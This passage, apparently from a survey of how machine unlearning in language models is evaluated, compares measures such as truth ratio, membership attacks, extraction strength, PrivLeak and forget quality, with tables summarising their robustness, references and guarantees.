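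| Measure | Telling the two groups apart | Stability under rounding | Stability under retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Min-K% attack | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

Extraction strength measures how little of an answer a model must be given before it completes the rest. It ranked first overall in Dorna and colleagues' comparison. Membership attacks detected knowledge well but were easy to fool, so Dorna and colleagues warn against relying on them alone. But they tested the truth ratio and the membership attacks directly, not the p-value or PrivLeak calculated from them.

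Forget quality and PrivLeak both remain in use. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) reports them side by side, on the grounds that no single measure is both faithful and robust. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) repeated the comparison with 20 measures, and its own measure, which examines the model's internal activity, ranked first. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) uses the same kind of check for models that process images as well as text.

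There is also evidence that membership attacks measure something different from closeness to retraining. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) made 234 unlearned models that answer questions about images. They measured how well an attack separated forgotten from unseen examples, and how far each model's accuracy on forgotten and retained questions was from a retrained model's. The correlation between these two measures was $-0.14$, with a 95% confidence interval from $-0.33$ to 0.06. Two accuracy figures describe a model only crudely, and whether a model seems closer to the retrained one also depends on what is compared. Among models that still worked well on retained data, 78% had moved closer to the retrained model in accuracy, while 94% had moved further away in their internal activity.

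### The tests side by side

In this table, "rare exposure" means a small share of forgotten examples that an attacker could identify with near certainty.

| Test | Retrained models needed | Reference | Sensitivity to rare exposure | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score divergence | None | Held-out data on the unlearned model | Partial, because it averages log-ratios | Limits one attack's average success |
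| Proof of $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning | None | All possible retrained models | High, if $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small | Limits every test of the unlearned model |
| Competition's estimate of $\varepsilon$ | 512 or more | The same example on retrained models | High per example, low in the final score | None |
| Auditor's lower bound on $\varepsilon$ | None | Batches left out of training | Partial, because the auditor can skip uncertain batches | Can refute a claimed $\varepsilon$ when $\delta=0$ |
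| Retrain-free Jensen-Shannon divergence | None | Unseen data on the original model | Low | None |
| SWAP test | None | Test set, with roles exchanged | Low | Retraining has zero advantage |
| *TOFU*'s forget quality | One | The same questions on a retrained model | Low | A low p-value is evidence of a difference |
| FADE | One | A retrained model's answers | Partial, if the sampled answers include it | The true value is zero only if answers match |
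| PrivLeak | One | Held-out texts, corrected by a retrained model | Low | None |
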